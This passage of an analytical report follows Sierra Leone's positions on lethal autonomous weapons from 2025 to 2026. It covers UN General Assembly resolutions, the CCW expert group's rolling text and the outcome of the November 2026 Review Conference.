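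Others replied to the 21 by pointing to the record of the Geneva talks. Egypt said that the Group was working under a mandate almost a decade old while the technology advanced quickly, and Brazil complained that states were treating consensus as a veto over substance and even agendas. Amnesty International wanted the Assembly to open treaty negotiations the following year. Neither Acheson nor Human Rights Watch reports that Kabba asked for this. His argument for including every country would support negotiations in New York, but it would also fit with more consultations alongside the Geneva talks.

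Sierra Leone spoke once more, on the second day, in the session on regional and global conferences, presumably about the Freetown conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the speakers in every session, and Sierra Leone is not among those listed for the legal, humanitarian, security, technological or ethical discussions. Algeria spoke in four of those five, Nigeria in two, and Egypt, Malawi and South Africa in one each.

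Sierra Leone did not use the thematic sessions to say which weapons a treaty should ban or how much human control is enough, two questions the Freetown delegates had left open a year earlier. Small delegations cannot cover everything, and a minister's opening speech carries more political weight than a comment from the floor.

### The First Committee statement of October 2025

Fawundu gave Sierra Leone's most explicit statement of the period on autonomous weapons on 9 October 2025, in the First Committee's general debate. He aligned his country with the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, then spoke in a "national capacity". When discussing autonomous weapons, he invoked Sierra Leone's role as chair of ECOWAS but did not claim to speak for its other members.

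Fawundu then misdescribed resolution 78/241. He stressed the importance of "the Path Towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument", which he said the resolution had adopted. The resolution adopted no such path, though it does ask the Secretary-General to gather the views of states, as he went on to say. The mistake most likely came from Sierra Leone's own conference in Freetown, whose theme was West Africa's path towards treaty negotiations. Someone drafting the speech may have attached that theme to the UN resolution, which Sierra Leone had sponsored.

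The mistake makes the Assembly look more committed to a treaty than it was. Fawundu also left out more recent steps that would have supported his case better, including resolution 79/62 and the consultations where his own minister had spoken five months earlier.

He next asked for "subregional accountability standards and operational frameworks for the procurement, transfer, and deployment" of autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this meant rules on how West African armies should buy and use these weapons. Such rules would be hard to reconcile with Gberie's 2024 description of them as weapons designed to work "without any meaningful human intervention", or with a ban on all of them, since there would be no reason to regulate the purchase of weapons nobody may own.

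The request fits a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations, since governments would need rules for buying, transferring and deploying the weapons that stayed legal. Standards on transfer would also address Bio's fear that the weapons will reach insurgents. These standards could build on the region's small arms convention, as Bah had proposed. Fawundu spoke more generally of building on existing treaties.

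But Fawundu described only the regulatory half of that design. He supported "ongoing UN efforts toward a legally binding instrument" without saying what the instrument should prohibit, and he did not mention meaningful human control. The only prohibition he endorsed in this part of the speech was in resolution 75/31, on new types of weapons of mass destruction, which do not ordinarily include autonomous weapons. He did not explain the connection.

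The statement is compatible with the position Sierra Leone had backed since 2023, but on its own it would be poor evidence of that position. If ECOWAS wrote procurement standards before anyone had agreed on a list of banned weapons, those standards could legitimise purchases that a treaty would later forbid. Sierra Leone could avoid this by asking its neighbours to rule out certain weapons first, such as those that nobody can meaningfully control.

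### Draft L.41 and resolution 80/57

Five days after Fawundu spoke, Austria and 20 other states put forward that year's text, draft L.41. Sierra Leone was again the only African country among the sponsors listed on the draft. Cabo Verde joined later, and the draft ended up with 31 sponsors.

After the May meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* urged governments to meet again in New York and to pass a more ambitious resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

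Draft L.41 encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not provide for a meeting. (The Assembly did agree to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI more broadly, under a separate resolution covered by the United Nations press service.) The draft called on CCW parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument" that the Geneva group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations", but set no date for those negotiations. It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but left out his 2026 target, and it added his remark that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction".

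The wording became slightly weaker before the vote. The original draft affirmed that international humanitarian, human rights and criminal law apply to autonomous weapons. The corrected version in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) drops the reference to criminal law, under which individuals stand trial for war crimes. This was a loss for states worried about who is accountable for a machine's mistakes, although removing the reference does not change the law.

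The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations library. These totals do not show how Sierra Leone voted.

In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating urgently. The campaign had reason to think governments would accept more, since Human Rights Watch reported that more than 120 countries supported treaty negotiations, and in September 42 states had told the Geneva group they were ready to negotiate.

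The sponsors also had reason to be cautious, because the Geneva group's mandate ran until 2026 and a call for separate negotiations could have given opponents an excuse to stop cooperating there. The Assembly's practical requests also now mentioned future negotiations, which those in resolution 78/241 had not. Whether that was worth another year's wait depended on what the CCW parties did in 2026.

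The compromise was awkward for Sierra Leone. The Freetown delegates had promised to support "urgent negotiation", and Kabba had argued that every UN member should help write the rules. But draft L.41, to which Sierra Leone put its name, left the next step to the CCW's parties and encouraged more countries to join the convention, much as the 21 states had recommended in May.

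## The Geneva talks and the Review Conference, September 2025 to December 2026

Draft L.41 had left the next step to the CCW's parties, whose expert group had one year remaining in its mandate. Sierra Leone backed the group's working text in two joint statements and through the African Group, and in October 2026 it sponsored a General Assembly draft urging the parties to start negotiating. The parties did not start negotiations at their five-yearly Review Conference that November, but gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

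### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023, the parties had given the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". Elements are the possible contents of an agreement, such as a definition or a list of duties. Because the mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted a voluntary code could work on the same text without conceding anything.

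The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a first "rolling text" at the second session of 2024, combining states' proposals with the Group's earlier work. Delegates went through it for ten days a year, and he revised it between sessions. The version of 5 June 2026 became the core of the draft final report. He told the last session that its task was to deliver the elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

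The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, joined to other technology, that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A later United Nations transcript records in den Bosch explaining that the description depends on what the system can do, not what its designers intended. A weapon is not covered if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the timing and the specific target, or a specific group such as a military formation they have identified. But if they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the machine works out which vehicles to hit, the weapon is covered.

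The Group's description avoids the difficulty with Gberie's 2024 definition because it also includes weapons that people supervise and could use lawfully, which leaves something for regulations to cover.

Like the Freetown Communiqué, the rolling text combined prohibitions with restrictions. Versions before the last week of talks included a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, but no explicit ban on weapons aimed at people, which Sri Lanka and the Holy See were still requesting on 31 August 2026. The 2025 text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for weapons it did not prohibit. Delegates spent much of the September 2025 session discussing what that phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

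### "Ready to move ahead"

On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 39 parties, with Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand joining as observers. Sierra Leone, Lesotho and Malawi were the only African signatories. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and declared the signatories "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW".

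Because the promise is political, a signatory remains free to reject whatever the negotiators produce, and it has not agreed to every paragraph of a text that the group itself called "a work in progress". It would, however, find it awkward to oppose a negotiating mandate or to demand that talks start over. The signatories spoke only of "an instrument", without saying that it must be legally binding. On that point the statement is weaker than the Freetown Communiqué, which may help to explain why France, Germany and Pakistan could sign it. But by accepting the rolling text as a starting point, Sierra Leone associated itself for the first time with fairly detailed language on which weapons to ban and what human control to require.

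It also accepted the CCW as the forum, while the Freetown delegates had avoided choosing one. However, the CCW can't give every UN member the role that Kabba had wanted. Nigeria, the largest country in ECOWAS, for example, takes part only as an observer.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate made the usual case for the CCW, that a binding instrument without the countries building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa also warned against moving the subject elsewhere, saying that competing forums would deepen divisions, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

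But consensus also lets a party delay the work over matters that have little to do with weapons. At the August 2026 session, Russia agreed to the rules of procedure only if non-governmental groups made no accusations against states. If they did, its delegate said, the decision on the rules would become "null and void". Stop Killer Robots had argued in 2024 for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", which describes the General Assembly much better than the CCW. After signing Brazil's statement, Sierra Leone could still take the issue to the Assembly if the Geneva talks failed, and it went on sponsoring resolutions there. But those resolutions also sent the work back to Geneva, so by late 2025 Sierra Leone was supporting the same route to a treaty in both forums.

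### Who spoke for Sierra Leone in 2026

In a statement at the March 2026 session, the African Group stressed its support for a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the monitoring project Automated Decision Research. The tally does not name the delegate who read the statement. On 31 August, Algeria read the Group's next statement on behalf of the African states that are party to the CCW.

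Those states found the June text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations" and hoped that the Review Conference would adopt a negotiating mandate. They wanted to keep the combination of prohibitions and restrictions, and said that late changes should not weaken the text's core. They were also more precise about human control than the Freetown delegates had been. They said that human judgement should come before control and inform it, and that practical measures should support both from a weapon's design to its use.

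In one sentence, however, the Group said it did not want the rules to constrain "the lawful development, acquisition and use" of technologies that states need for legitimate defence. Governments facing insurgencies have an obvious interest in such a clause, and Fawundu had also assumed that armies would buy some of these weapons when he requested West African procurement standards in 2025. But states could argue over which weapons a state "needs", and a government that disliked a particular ban could use the clause against it.

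Sierra Leone also joined the other group statement that day, an updated text that Brazil read out for 39 parties, including Cameroon, Lesotho and Mozambique. Nigeria and Thailand associated themselves with it as observers. In the end, 47 states supported the final version. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that had by then supported negotiations on the basis of the text. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128.

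Sierra Leone's support is well documented, but other delegations voiced it, whereas in 2021 Sierra Leone's own delegate spoke for a group. Automated Decision Research lists 25 countries that spoke at least five times in March 2026. No African country is on the list, though Sierra Leone may still have spoken up to four times.

Sierra Leone was active on other arms issues in 2026, so a lack of interest in arms control is an unlikely explanation. On 1 July it delivered the African Group's statement (2026) at a meeting on cluster munitions in Geneva, then added remarks in its national capacity (Sierra Leone, 2026). In the last week of August it spoke for the Group again, at the annual conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, and described the treaty's purpose as reducing the suffering caused by "illicit and poorly regulated trade" in arms (African Group, 2026). This concern fits the priority Sierra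 Leone gave to small arms at the Security Council.

The calendar probably explains more. The Arms Trade Treaty conference ran from 24 to 28 August. The expert group's chair held informal consultations on 25 August on most of the paragraphs still in dispute, and the group's final session opened the following Monday. A mission with few diplomats would have struggled to prepare for both the conference and the expert group's talks. The chair also asked delegations to skip general statements and comment on individual paragraphs, which favours governments that can send military lawyers and engineers. A small mission that agrees with a statement made on behalf of several states can reasonably rely on it instead of speaking separately.

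That arrangement works well for expressing support but less well for defending specific wording. By the final morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken at least ten times.

### The report of September 2026

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", and it was at least substantial compared with the Group's earlier output. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the most detailed account of the contents. Under the report, states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should suitably limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and make it possible to switch a system off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the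 machine too much. Nobody can transfer responsibility for using a weapon to the machine.

Much had gone missing in the last week. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil, Ireland and Norway listed some of the losses:

- the requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable, and that people be able to trace what they did;
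- fresh legal reviews after someone modifies a system;
- human authorisation for major changes to a weapon's mission or targets;
- references to ethics;
- the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

France and Spain said the report kept the two-part design, while Cuba said the design was gone. The ICRC, which attended as an observer, thought the Group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law without turning them into specific guidance. The structure is still there, as France and Spain said, but if the prohibitions only repeat existing law, they add little to what Russia had already accepted in 2023.

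For Sierra Leone, the cuts affected two concerns raised in Freetown. Delegates there had tied human control to ethics as well as law, and the cuts removed the references to ethics. Bio's main worry was proliferation, and the summary of the elements by in den Bosch has no heading for sales or transfers. Brazil's group, which included Sierra Leone, had offered to accept other wording if it preserved "the core tenets of the draft report". Brazil itself concluded that the result had "important shortcomings" but was still a firm foundation for negotiations.

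Opponents of a treaty made sure that the consensus would not commit them to one. Türkiye put on record that the Group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, and that references to human control created no new legal standard. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the Group to "remain a forum for discussions". It accepted that people must control these weapons but said each state should decide how. The United States praised the report and asked for more time, probably several years, to work out how existing law applies.

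South Africa was the only African government to speak in that debate. It asked for "a clear negotiating mandate" and said a return to open-ended discussion would be hard to justify. The ICRC's delegate called the old mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and urged states to begin work on a protocol.

### Draft L.37 in the General Assembly

Seven weeks later the First Committee took up the question. Draft L.37 called on the CCW's parties to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Sierra Leone co-sponsored it with Egypt and Nigeria, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an analysis by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research group.

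This was the strongest text on the subject that Sierra Leone had sponsored in the Assembly, since none of the three earlier resolutions had called for negotiations to begin. It came closest to what the Freetown delegates had promised to support, although it still left the negotiating to the CCW. This time, two of Africa's most populous states also joined Sierra Leone as sponsors.

The Committee approved the draft on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the much milder resolution of 2023. As a sponsor, Sierra Leone very probably voted yes.

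Most African states supported the draft. Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained, a softer position for Burundi, which had voted against the 2025 resolution. Hassen sees the abstentions as a sign that the African position may be less widely shared than its supporters hope. The sign is small, since two abstentions would not prevent the African Group from asking for a treaty, but the Group's statements do not show such differences.

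### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a video message from Guterres, who asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. By then, Sierra Leone had supported negotiations in Brazil's statement, the African Group's statement and draft L.37. Sierra Leone also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which submitted a paper calling for urgent work on a binding instrument under the convention.

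Governments arrived with very different plans for the expert group, which 日本時事新聞 sets out from the conference documents:

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
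| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument, nature undecided | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said careful use of autonomy could reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria's group replied that more discussion would only repeat old arguments, and that negotiators could settle the remaining points.

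The talks overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The parties endorsed the September elements and told the experts to turn them into an instrument explaining which rules of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how to carry out those rules. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts must recommend a legal form for the instrument in their 2028 report, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

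This is some progress, because the Group will now write the instrument instead of a list of elements for one. It also falls well short of what Sierra Leone and the African Group had supported. The experts will meet for 20 days over two years, fewer than Austria's group wanted for 2027 alone. The parties did not commit to producing a treaty, and Guterres's target of concluding one by 2026 can no longer be met.

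The final document does not name the governments that objected. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, blames large arms producers "like the US and Russia" for the weak result. The summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) singles out Russia. The American working paper and Russia's September statement support naming both countries as objectors. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on binding rules.

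The parties also failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference, and they could not formally review the convention. Russia's dispute over non-governmental groups may have contributed. Whatever the wording of the mandate, this was a discouraging result for Sierra Leone, which had accepted the CCW as the place to negotiate.

The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. They must adopt their report by consensus, so a recommendation for a binding protocol will need the consent of the United States and Russia, which both voted in October against asking for negotiations.
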